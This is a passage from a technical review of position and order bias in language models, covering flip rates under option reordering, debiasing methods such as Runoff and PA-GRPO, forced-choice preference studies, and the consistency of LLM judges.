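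Laya's confidence predicts its flips fairly well. The researchers split the questions into three equal groups by Laya's average confidence across the orders. The released model flipped on 54% of the questions in the least confident group, 16% in the middle group and 8% in the most confident group. Retraining with shuffled options made flips rarer, but they remained concentrated where confidence was low. By the original cutoffs, 761 of the 951 questions now fell in the most confident group, and the retrained model flipped on only 0.7% of them. It flipped on 29% of the 171 questions in the middle group and 14 of the 19 in the least confident group.

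High confidence doesn't rule out a flip, though. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) tested decision models for demographic bias. One of them, Laya, chose A with 83% probability when A was "poor people", and with 84% probability when the groups were swapped and A was "rich people". Another, Von, which is designed to ignore option order, never flipped in the test.

Voting across orders barely helped the released Laya. A vote weighted by confidence raised its accuracy from 69.1% to 69.7% and took about four times as much computation. Most of its errors were therefore not the result of an unlucky order. For the version retrained with shuffled options, voting made almost no difference to accuracy (86.3% and 86.2%).

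Laya's results on the questions in Tamil are the clearest example of a model becoming more consistent without learning much about the answers. After retraining with shuffled options, its flip rate on these questions fell from 89% to 11%, but its accuracy rose only from 36% to 39%, still close to guessing.

One message in Bengali reported a server error during an image upload and should have gone to the technical department. When the departments were listed in three different orders, the released model chose billing, technical and other. The retrained model chose billing every time. A reordering test would have detected the released model's uncertainty but not the retrained model's mistake.

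Retraining can also leave a position bias that ordinary questions rarely reveal. The researchers gave the models 12 options with identical descriptions, so only an option's position and name could affect the choice. The released Laya gave the most likely position 4.9 times the probability of the least likely. The ratio was 1.4 after retraining with a fixed order, 2.2 after retraining with shuffled options, and 1.2 with the parallel layout. The shuffled version flipped less than the fixed-order one on real questions but had a stronger bias when the descriptions were identical. Its low flip rate may therefore depend on having clear questions.

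The test questions were unusually clear. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote each text to fit a chosen label, then labeled it again without seeing the first label, and the researchers discarded any text whose two labels differed. This removed many of the ambiguous texts on which a model could flip because it had no preference between the answers. Qwen3.8-27B also wrote the training examples, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from learning Qwen's style. A model from a different family agreed with 94% to 99% of the test labels it checked, which makes gross errors unlikely but isn't a substitute for human labels.

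### Removing flips without retraining

Changing a model without retraining it is a cleaner test, because the model can't learn anything new. Liu and colleagues did this using tree attention, a method similar to the parallel layout. The model processes each option using the question but not the other options, starts every option from the same position, and compares the options in a final step. Their baseline model gave different answers in 12.7% of pairs of orders, averaged over seven datasets. Switching it to tree attention reduced this to zero and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 67.9% to 66.8%. A model trained with tree attention from the start also never changed its answer between orders, and it matched the baseline's accuracy.

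A model with no flips can still be wrong most of the time. On the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro, the model trained with tree attention had a flip rate of zero but got 37.9% right, compared with 38.7% for the baseline. If flip rate measured uncertainty, a rate of zero would suggest that the model was completely certain of its answers.

Isolating the options too strictly harms accuracy. Liu and colleagues also tested a design that processes each option without the question as context, and its accuracy fell to 60.5%. It did especially badly on questions with a negation, such as those asking which statement is not true. PriDe, which divides out the same position bias for every question, left accuracy unchanged but widened the gap between average accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly in every order. This suggests that most of the baseline's order effects varied from question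 to question.

Huang and colleagues removed flips without changing the model's internals at all. Their method, Runoff, works in two stages:

1. Score each option alone, as in the order-free measure. Keep the highest-scoring options until they hold at least 99% of the probability, with a minimum of three.
2. Rank these finalists by score and ask the question in every rotation of that ranking. Average the log-probabilities for each finalist and choose the highest.

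Neither stage uses the original order of the options, so the answer can't depend on it as long as the model responds identically to identical requests. The table's figures are averages over five datasets, and the flip rate is for one shuffle.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, all rotations averaged | Accuracy, Runoff | Flips, ordinary | Flips, all rotations averaged | Flips, Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
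| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 66.8% | 65.8% | 22.8% | 11.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 73.0% | 73.8% | 72.2% | 14.4% | 7.1% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 75.4% | 77.2% | 77.0% | 13.2% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Jev 1.13 | 80.6% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% |

Averaging all the rotations doesn't remove every flip, because shuffling the options changes which set of rotations the method uses. JEV still flipped occasionally under Runoff because it can return different probabilities for the same request. Runoff did worst on reasoning questions, where the correct answer more often failed to reach the final.

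Runoff is the clearest evidence that flips can disappear while uncertainty stays the same, because its first stage is the measure of uncertainty. Qwen3-8B's order-free certainty was below 90% on 24% of the 20-option questions. Runoff doesn't change that figure, but it reduces the flip rate from 18% to zero.

A model can have a zero flip rate while its position bias is unchanged. In one variant of Runoff, the model saw the finalists only once, ranked by their scores. Its answers never flipped, but its accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 69.0% for the full method. Huang and colleagues think the model's position bias favored whichever option the ranking put first. Sorting the options alphabetically before every question would also eliminate flips, without reducing the model's bias or improving its knowledge.

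Removing order effects can also reveal a preference they had hidden. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* describes an easy question about what kind of energy a radiator gives off, to which Phi-3-mini answered A in all four rotations. In the three rotations where the right answer, heat, was not at A, heat got 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and the option at A (electrical, solar or light) got the rest. Heat would easily win if the probabilities were averaged over the rotations, so the changes in the model's answer reflect its bias toward A more than any doubt between heat and a particular rival.

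### Changing the prompt

Prompting can change how often a model flips without a similar change in accuracy, and vice versa. Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini answer MMLU questions in its own words before seeing the options, then used a language model to match each answer to an option. Over four rotations of the options, the flip rate fell by 7.6 points from 20.3%, with no significant change in accuracy. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason before choosing raised its accuracy by 6.5 points but lowered its flip rate only from 54.7% to 53.3%.

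Reasoning still seems to have reduced Llama's position bias, since the standard deviation of its accuracy across the positions of the right answer fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points. Neither the flip rate nor accuracy alone would show this change. Llama may have stopped favoring particular positions overall while remaining inconsistent on individual questions, or its reasoning may have added noise, causing new flips that replaced some of those caused by bias.

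### Rewarding agreement

Developers can also directly train a model to give the same answer regardless of the order of the options. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adapts GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. The adapted version, PA-GRPO, collects answers to a question with its options in five orders (the four rotations and the reverse) and compares them all together.

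Each answer earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. It earns another +1 if it matches the most common choice across all the orders, and −1 if it doesn't. Smaller rewards cover length and format.

This scheme can reward a model for being consistently wrong. If the most common choice is wrong, it earns −1 + 1 = 0 and the right answer earns +1 − 1 = 0, so the main rewards don't favor the right answer. If the most common choice is right, it earns +2 and every other answer earns −2.

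The researchers tested the models on all 24 orders of the four answer options. Their consistency score is the average share of orders that produce the most common answer, so it doesn't equal one minus the flip rate. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B before training, after ordinary GRPO and after PA-GRPO, on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA and on TinyMMLU, a 100-question version of MMLU.

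| Version | GPQA accuracy | GPQA consistency | TinyMMLU accuracy | TinyMMLU consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3% | 40.0% | 54.2% | 68.9% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 29.5% | 55.6% | 67.3% | 77.9% |
| PA-GRPO | 32.1% | 57.2% | 67.9% | 81.9% |

On GPQA, Llama's consistency rose by 17 points while its accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. Most of that gain came from ordinary GRPO, which doesn't reward agreement, and some of it may have come from practice with the answer format. The permutation-aware part added only 1.6 points of consistency on GPQA and 4 points on TinyMMLU, where accuracy hardly changed. Doubling the weight of the agreement reward raised consistency on GPQA by another 0.8 points and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Both changes are too small to mean much.

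Any training that reduces order sensitivity makes the reordering test harder to interpret. Before the training, an answer that stays the same after reordering is some evidence that the model strongly prefers it. Afterward, the model can also keep answers it only weakly prefers, so a stable answer is weaker evidence of certainty.

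## Forced choices between preferences: indifference or distortion

A question such as "Which do you prefer, $3,000 or a car?" has no correct answer, so a model that changes its choice when the options are reordered doesn't necessarily lack knowledge. It may like the two options equally, or the order may distort its choice, so that it prefers one but picks the other because of its position in the list. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by checking the model's choices against an answer key.

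The difference matters to anyone who uses forced choices to find out what a model values. If flips reflect indifference, it is fair to count a flip as half a vote for each option. If flips hide preferences, counting them this way makes the preferences look weaker than they are.

### "Always A" as a sign of indifference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each prompt labeled two outcomes A and B and allowed only one of those letters as an answer. The researchers usually ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, then repeated this with the outcomes swapped and pooled the answers from both orders. They fitted the results with Thurstone's model, in which each outcome has a typical value and its own amount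 of noise.

On some pairs, a model gave the same letter in both orders. When this happened, GPT-4o often favored A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored B. Such pairs were rarer in larger models. An appendix to the paper argues that "always A" is a learned way to express indifference when a model has to choose, much as a person with no opinion might tick the first box on every line of a form.

The appendix gives two kinds of evidence. In the first, GPT-4o chose between a car and different amounts of money.

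| Amount | GPT-4o's choice with the money first | GPT-4o's choice with the car first |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Car | Car |
| $3,000 | Money | Car |
| $10,000 | Money | Money |

GPT-4o's choice depended on the order of the options only at $3,000. Its choices at lower and higher amounts were sensible and consistent, so the flip at $3,000 doesn't mean it has no preferences about money and cars.

The second kind of evidence covers a wide range of models. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities with and without averaging over the two orders, then checked how well each version predicted held-out choices. Averaging, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, made the predictions markedly better. They reason from this that 50–50 must be the right description of these pairs, and call it strong evidence that the models were indifferent.

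### A biased model would pass the same tests

A model with an ordinary position bias would produce both results even if it were never indifferent. This objection rests on the choice models alone, since the appendix has no experiment that distinguishes the two explanations.

Suppose a model values X at 3, Y at 2 and Z at 1, adds 1.5 to whichever option comes first, and always picks the option with the higher total. If Y comes before X, the model picks Y, because 2 + 1.5 is more than 3. If Z comes before Y, it picks Z, because 1 + 1.5 is more than 2. But it picks X over Z in either order, because 1 + 1.5 is less than 3. Someone who asked each question once, in the orders above, would find that the model prefers Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z, a cycle that no set of utilities can fit.

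Averaging over both orders gives 50–50 for X and Y, 50–50 for Y and Z, and 100% for X over Z. Utilities fit these averages much better, although the model isn't indifferent between any two of the options. The better fit therefore doesn't show that the flips express indifference, but it does support a different claim in the appendix, that models can have consistent preferences underneath their order effects.

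The car example has the same weakness. With the money first, GPT-4o switches from the car to the money somewhere between $1,000 and $3,000. With the car first, it switches somewhere between $3,000 and $10,000. If it values money in proportion to the logarithm of the amount, a constant bias would put its true break-even point at the geometric mean of the two switching points, somewhere between about $1,700 and $5,500. Since $3,000 is within that range, GPT-4o could prefer either the car or the $3,000.

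Testing more amounts would narrow this range but would not distinguish a bias from an undecided zone, because both can predict the same choices. It could, however, rule out exact indifference. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000, it should prefer the car to $2,900 and prefer $3,100 to the car, assuming it prefers more money to less. If it answered A in both orders at all three amounts, it would have to be ignoring small differences or treating the options as hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues mention the second possibility in general terms, as a gap in an agent's preferences.

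In an online discussion of the paper, a critic suggested estimating a utility for position itself along with the utilities of the outcomes. This order term would measure how much an option gains from being listed first. In the car example, moving the money from second place to first reduces the amount required for GPT-4o to choose it by a factor of between one and ten. The critic noted that the favored position can vary between questions, which would complicate the estimate, and later granted that the indifference explanation made a lot of sense.

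Another participant thought order effects needed no special treatment, because Thurstone's model already includes random variation and order is one more source of it. This works well enough when the order effect is small. But order pushes a choice in a known direction by a similar amount each time, so a large effect doesn't behave like normally distributed noise. Suppose the latent difference between two options is 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and order adds or subtracts 4. Averaged over both orders, the language model picks its preferred option 51% of the time, but treating the order effect as extra variance of the same size predicts 69%.

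It is also unclear whether GPT-4o's bias was toward a label or a position. Mazeika and colleagues tried other labels, such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2, and the fitted utilities barely changed. But those utilities already average over both orders, so most of any bias toward a label or position would have canceled out.

### Preferences that appear at a higher temperature

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tried to separate indifference from distortion by changing the sampling temperature. At temperature 0, a model gives its most probable answer almost every time, so a strong enough position bias can hide a preference completely. At temperature 1, its answers vary, and a preference may show up in how often it picks each option.

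They tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on two tasks: picking the better color for a child's room and picking the stronger of two job candidates. Each task had four tiers of quality. The colors ranged from shades such as sky blue to black and burgundy, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the resumes, for four professions. The researchers sort preferences into three classes by a model's choices across both orders:

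| Class | At temperature 0 | At temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Picks the same option in both orders | Picks that option more than half the time |
| Fragile | Picks the same position in both orders | Picks one option more than half the time |
| Indifferent | Picks the same position in both orders | Picks each option half the time |

They illustrate a fragile preference with two options worth 5 and 5.1 to a model that adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0 it always picks the first. If temperature 1 adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option, the better option wins 87.5% of the time when it is first and 37.5% when it is second, or 62.5% overall. The model has the same preference at temperature 0, but the 0.2 bonus for coming first outweighs the 0.1 difference in value.

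For each model and tier, Yin and colleagues chose a pair of colors in which neither consistently won. On all 12 pairs, the model picked the same position at least 98% of the time at temperature 0. They then collected 600 answers per pair at temperature 1, half in each order. On eight of the pairs, the model picked one color significantly more often than the other. They conclude that order can reverse strict preferences, not just break ties.

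The count of eight is a poor measure of how strong those preferences were. Most of the splits were small, such as 56–44 or 54–46. With 100 answers per pair, only three splits of the observed sizes would have been significant. With 10,000 answers, even a 51–49 split would be. Two colors are unlikely to have exactly the same appeal to a model, so with enough answers nearly every pair would count as a fragile preference.

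The study's test can also miss preferences, because it treats the answers as 600 tosses of a fair coin. GPT-4o-mini picked whichever of its two best colors came first about 98% of the time, and each order was used for half the answers. With no preference between the colors, its answers would therefore nearly always split within about one point of 50–50. The actual split was 53–47, but the study counts this as not significant.

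The order-term model gives a rough estimate of how strong the preferences would be without the order effect. Across both orders, Claude 3 Haiku picked black over hot pink 61% of the time and picked the first color only 15% of the time. These figures imply that it picked black about 26% of the time when black came first and 96% when it came second. Averaging the log-odds of these two rates gives a preference for black of about 74%. The table applies the same calculation to five of the eight pairs.

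| Model | Preferred color | Other color | First color picked | Preferred color picked | Estimate without order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Hot pink | Burgundy | 16% | 65% | 87% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Black | Hot pink | 15% | 61% | 74% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Pale linen | Oyster | 20% | 64% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Gentle coral | Buttercream yellow | 89% | 56% | 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Onyx | Obsidian | 21% | 56% | 59% |

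These estimates could easily be off by ten points, since the rates for the first color come from only 100 answers per pair. But a model that would pick one color about three times as often as another isn't indifferent in the usual sense, yet at temperature 0 its choice depended entirely on order. The top three rows are therefore fairly good evidence of distortion. The last row is close to a tie, so calling it a reversed preference exaggerates the problem.

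An undecided zone would give the same estimates, so it can't be ruled out even for the top rows. But it would have to be wide enough to include preferences of three to one. "Undecided" would then mean only that the model follows its habit instead of its preference, which is hard to distinguish from bias.

The resumes gave weaker results. Yin and colleagues found a significant preference in five of 12 pairs. None of the five came from Claude 3 Haiku, whose answers split almost 50–50 in every tier. But in a separate test at temperature 1, the model picked the second resume in all 192 comparisons from the weakest tier. A position bias that strong pulls the average over both orders almost to 50%, so it can hide a preference even at temperature 1. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that an even split at temperature 1 leaves the cause of the order effect unknown.

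Their comparisons of men and women also show position overriding a preference. When GPT-4o-mini compared a man with a woman at temperature 0, it picked the candidate in its favored position 92.8% of the time. It leaned toward women, picking them 54.8% of the time, and when it picked the candidate in the other position, that candidate was usually the woman.

### A bias that depends on quality

The favored position changed with the quality of the options. The table shows how often each model picked the first option at temperature 1. Yin and colleagues tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger model, on colors only.

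| Model and task | Best tier | Second tier | Third tier | Worst tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colors | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colors | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, colors | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, colors | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, resumes | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, resumes | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, resumes | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

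Every model favored the first option in the best tier and the second option in the worst tier. The color prompts had no letters or numbers, so label bias can't explain the pattern.

The reversal is some evidence against the idea that models use a fixed answer to show indifference. A model could signal "no preference" by choosing the same position every time, and Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each tended to favor one letter across all their uncertain pairs. A position bias that depends on the options' quality looks more like part of how the model evaluates them. Yin and colleagues suggest that models may judge options against a reference point learned in training, which would inflate good options and penalize bad ones, though they don't test this. The two studies used different models and questions, so both descriptions could be right.

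Choices among three colors also don't fit a simple habit of picking the first or last option. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always picked whichever of three whites was listed in the middle. Llama 3 8B, choosing among three light colors in its second tier, picked the first and last equally often and never the middle one.

The reversal also makes a model's bias easy to underestimate. Averaged over the four tiers of colors, GPT-4o-mini picked the first option 60% of the time, which would suggest only a mild preference for the first option. Yin and colleagues propose using the direction of the bias as information. Both options may be good if a model picks whichever comes first, and poor if it picks whichever comes second. A flip could then indicate how good the options are as well as how close they are.

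### Several rankings in one model

An even split can also come from a model with strong but conflicting preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven open-weight models four sets of 50 items. The models had to pick the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger US city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings, with random letters as labels.

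The researchers first tested whether a single ranking with noise could explain the choices. If every item has the same kind of noise, and X usually beats Y while Y usually beats Z, then X should beat Z at least as often as either of those happens. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and task. Some choices were circular. In the car dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

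Some violations of the rule have simpler explanations. Mazeika and colleagues use a version of Thurstone's model in which some outcomes can be noisier than others, and this can break the rule even if there is only one ranking. A position bias that varies between pairs can also break it. Suppose X beats Y 73% of the time because the latent difference between them is 1 and the pair has no order effect. If X and Z have a latent difference of 2 but an order term of 4, X might beat Z only 56% of the time.

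Neither explanation accounts for a circle in results averaged over both orders. In both cases, the option with the higher underlying value wins more than half the time, so a single ranking would fit the majority choice in every pair. Circles are therefore better evidence that a model has no single ranking, if there are enough answers to rule out chance.

Chawla and colleagues also repeated their test within each combination of wording and order, and still found significant violations. They take this as a sign that order effects didn't cause them, but fixing the order doesn't remove an order effect. In the example with X, Y and Z above, asking each question in only one order created the circle. The pooled results are the better control, because each pair appears equally often in both orders.

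Their alternative is a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models. For each answer, the language model in effect draws one of up to five rankings at random, then either follows it or tosses a coin:

P(X over Y) = Σ w_k × [a_k / 2 + (1 − a_k) × σ(Δ_k)]

Here w_k is the probability of using ranking k, a_k is the chance of a coin toss under that ranking, and Δ_k is the latent difference between X and Y in it. The researchers fitted the mixture to some of the pairs and used it to predict the rest. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the isotopes. On the dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, Gemma 3 12B about two and DeepSeek-R1 14B nearly five.

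Suppose a model uses two rankings equally often, and picks X 95% of the time under one and Y 95% of the time under the other. Its answers split 50–50, but it is never indifferent when it answers. If asked the same question twice in the same order, it would contradict itself about half the time. GPT-4o instead showed an "always A" pattern, in which its choice between the car and $3,000 depended on the order. A random mixture could explain that pattern only if the order affected which ranking the model used, and the fitted mixture doesn't include such an effect.

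A model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, although Denver is the 19th largest US city. The cities have one correct order by population, so this inconsistency comes from a lack of knowledge. On jokes or moral dilemmas, the same pattern could reflect conflicting tastes, and we can't tell which it is from the choices alone. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar data, and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings.

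### Counting a flip as half a preference

How researchers count flips can change how strong a preference seems. Laurito and colleagues (2025) reported that language models tend to prefer descriptions written by language models to ones written by people. Five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, with each pair shown in both orders. Żatuchin (*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, 2026) reanalyzed 21,828 of these choices to see whether each model especially favored its own writing. The average advantage for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

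For 27 sets of choices, the data also include how often the model picked the first description. Żatuchin calls an item "decided by position" if the model picked the same position in both orders. Between 8% and 84% of the items in a set were decided by position, with a median of 40%. Models favored the first position in some sets and the second in others. Llama 3.1 70B picked the first description 92% of the time when it judged Mixtral's product descriptions, while GPT-3.5 did so only 11% of the time when it judged GPT-4's film summaries.

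When position decides an item, the model-written text and the human-written text each win once, which pulls the overall result toward 50%. Leaving these items out changed a set's result by 14.5 points on average and by as much as 42.

Position bias made Llama 3.1 70B appear to favor its own writing less than other models did. It chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time, while the other models chose Llama's descriptions about 83% of the time. Position decided 72% of the items when Llama judged, but only 26% on average when the other models judged the same descriptions. If each item decided by position counts as half a win, Llama must have chosen its own text on about 96% of the remaining items, because 0.28 × 96% + 0.72 × 50% is about 63%. On items that position didn't decide, Llama chose its own descriptions about two percentage points more often than the other models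 did.

However, "decided by position" is too strong a label for some of these items, because each pair usually had only two answers, one per order. A model that chose at random, with no position bias, would pick the same position both times on half the items. GPT-3.5 was erratic even on the same set of film summaries on the same day, picking the first description 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another. Response noise may explain a good part of the 40% median, but not the sets in which a model picked the same position nine times out of ten.

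Llama chose its own text 63% of the time if items on which its choice flipped with the order count as half, and 96% if those items are left out. If Llama was indifferent on the flipped items, 63% is a fair summary. If position overrode its preferences, 63% is probably too low. But 96% may be too high, because the remaining items are those on which its preference was strong enough to overcome the bias. Estimating the weaker preferences would require many answers per item in each order, or the model's output probabilities.

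## Comparisons by language-model judges, with and without an "equal" answer

Developers often use a language model as a judge that reads two texts and picks the better one. Careful studies present each pair to the judge in both orders, which makes every comparison a reordering test. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, counts a pair as one the judge "cannot resolve" if the verdict changes with the order. This is the indifference explanation again, but here researchers can check it against human ratings of how far apart the texts are in quality.

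### Close and far pairs

A judge that flips because it can't tell which of two texts is better should flip mostly when they are similar in quality. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, reported this pattern for 15 judges, but part of it follows from how they measured quality. They took each candidate model's win rate against a fixed rival, counted a flip as half a win, and called the distance from 50% the quality gap. If a judge flips on every question, the win rate is 50% and the gap is zero. More generally, the share of consistent verdicts must be at least twice the gap, so a gap of 40 percentage points guarantees at least 80% consistency, whatever causes the flips.

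Their evidence about response noise is stronger. GPT-4o almost always gave the same answer when they repeated a prompt, even at temperature 1, but it was consistent across the two orders on only 76% of pairs of responses to open-ended questions from MT-Bench.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, used human ratings instead. They took 200 school texts from the CLEAR collection, for which teachers had compared pairs and picked the text students would understand more easily, and 200 student essays from ASAP 2.0, which human graders had scored from 1 to 6. Six language-model judges compared pairs from each collection in both orders. In the table, close pairs are the quarter with the smallest gaps in human rating, and far pairs are the quarter with the largest. The percentages show how often a judge picked the same text in both orders. The ranking columns show the correlation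 between the human ranking and the ranking implied by the judge's verdicts.

| Judge | CLEAR, close | CLEAR, far | CLEAR, ranking | ASAP, close | ASAP, far | ASAP, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.69 | 74% | 85% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.83 | 62% | 84% | 0.67 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70% | 92% | 0.76 | 65% | 94% | 0.73 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% | 97% | 0.79 | 77% | 94% | 0.69 |
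| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 0.68 | 19% | 53% | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% | 0.83 | 78% | 95% | 0.74 |

Every judge flipped more often on close pairs, and this time the pattern can't be an artifact of the judges' own verdicts. This is good evidence that flips depend on how much the texts differ. Brocai and Becker interpret the flips as indecision, but a position bias that overrides weak preferences would fit the data equally well.

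Each close ASAP pair consists of two essays with the same human score. Five of the six judges picked the same essay in both orders on 62% to 78% of these pairs, whereas random picks would match half the time. Equal human scores therefore don't mean a judge picks at random, although essays with the same score on a six-point scale may still differ in quality.

The direction of the bias depended on the task. When GPT-5.4-mini flipped, it favored the first text 97% of the time on CLEAR and 3% of the time on ASAP. Both Ministral models showed the same reversal.

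Gemma 3 4B was consistent on only 22% of all CLEAR pairs, and nearly all its flips favored whichever text came first. Yet its verdicts produced a ranking about as accurate as GPT-5.4-nano's, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. Since each text appears in many pairs, a minority of consistent verdicts was enough to place most texts roughly where people did.

Brocai and Becker explain this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-likelihoods of the two possible verdicts on a pair differ by exactly |Δ|. A wrong verdict barely distorts the ranking when the pair is close, because it is almost as likely as the right one, but distorts it heavily when the pair is far apart. They also simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs. The more of a judge's errors fell on far pairs, the worse its ranking was.

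Brocai and Becker tested how well five measures predict ranking accuracy, using 12 data points from six judges on two collections. Only consistency on far pairs was a significant predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.56 for consistency on all pairs and 0.25 for consistency on close pairs.

The 12 points aren't independent, because each judge contributes two. Without the two points from Gemma 3 4B, which is unusual, the correlation for far pairs is still about 0.85, going by the rounded figures, while the correlation for all pairs falls to about 0.25. The sample is too small to show that overall consistency is useless, since a true correlation of 0.5 would usually miss statistical significance. Consistency on far pairs also has a built-in advantage, because human ratings determine which pairs count as far. A judge that barely distinguishes between answers that people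 rate far apart will tend to score badly on both measures.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found a closer link between overall consistency and accuracy. Across 13 judges, inconsistency between the two orders had rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.89 with error rates on two benchmarks with known answers. They built an easy set of pairs, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard set, with answers all from one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones, and GPT-5 Chat on 14% and 44%. The 0.80 correlation comes from the easy set, which probably consists mostly of far pairs, so it fits Brocai and Becker's result. General ability could also explain both the judges' consistency and their accuracy, since they ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

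Feng and colleagues ran the same test on graduate students, whose verdicts were inconsistent on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33% of hard ones. But different students saw the two orders, so these figures include disagreements between people.

### When every pair is close

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that flips occur mostly on close pairs. Four models summarized 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, and four judges compared the summaries two at a time. Judges had favored longer summaries, so the researchers made the models revise each one until it was about a tenth as long as its article. They used two prompt layouts, one with the article before the two summaries and one with it after. Each judge compared 1,200 pairs in both orders with each layout.

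When the judges had to pick a winner, they flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs. To see whether they flipped on the most similar pairs, the researchers used numerical representations of the texts to score each pair's similarity, with identical texts scoring 1. Flipped pairs averaged 0.876 and consistent pairs 0.868. A second measure, based on who does what to whom in each summary, also showed almost no difference.

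The two studies are compatible, because nearly all of Zarei and colleagues' pairs were close in quality. The two summaries in a pair covered the same article at the same length and were almost paraphrases of each other. If the quality gaps are all small, they can't explain much about which pairs flip.

Similarity of wording also differs from similarity of quality. Two summaries could be identical except for one wrong number that makes one of them much worse. Two others could select different facts and be equally good. Without human ratings of the summaries, the study can't show whether flips were more common on pairs of similar quality.

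Zarei and colleagues conclude that judges fall back on position when they can't find a difference. The similarity scores don't test this, but the layouts give some relevant evidence. The table shows how often each judge picked the same position in both orders when it had to choose.

| Judge | Layout | First position both times | Second position both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article first | 52% | 1% |
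| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries first | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Article first | 11% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries first | 10% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | Article first | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | Summaries first | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Article first | 19% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Summaries first | 11% | 12% |

In seven of the eight rows, the judge favored the summary next to the article. Moving the article reversed the bias for three of the four judges, though only barely for GPT-OSS-120b. A fixed answer for "no preference", as Mazeika and colleagues proposed for GPT-4o's "always A", wouldn't depend on where the article is, so the layout seems to affect how the judge reads or weighs the summaries. This effect could still be limited to cases where the judge is nearly undecided.

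Response noise explains few of the flips by GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. Zarei and colleagues repeated identical prompts for 50 of the articles, and these two judges changed only 2% to 4% of their verdicts. GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b changed 11% to 15%, so noise may cause a sizable share of their flips.

The judges did have preferences among the summaries. A judge picking at random would choose in a circle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) for a quarter of all sets of three summaries. Among the sets where a judge was consistent on every pair, at most 1.7% produced a circle.

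### Letting the judge answer "equal"

Forced choices can't show how often a judge has no preference. Suppose a judge picks X 60% of the time. It may prefer X 60% of the time and Y 40%, or it may prefer X 50% of the time and Y 30%, and split the remaining 20% evenly because it has no preference. Zhang and colleagues prove this in general for their BayesJudge model. Offering "equal" as an answer could distinguish these cases, since an undecided judge should then answer "equal" in both orders instead of changing its choice when the order changes.

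In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges that saw two copies of the same text answered "tie" every time. Order affected their answers only when one text displayed citations and the other didn't. Order therefore changed how they weighed a visible difference, which would not be expected if they only used order to break ties. But identical texts are an easy case, since the judge only has to notice that they match.

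Zarei and colleagues repeated their comparisons with "equal" as a third answer. All the figures in the table are shares of pairs. The last column leaves out any pair that a judge called "equal" in either order.

| Judge and layout | Flips, forced choice | Flips, "equal" allowed | "Equal" in one order | "Equal" in both orders | Flips among pairs without "equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
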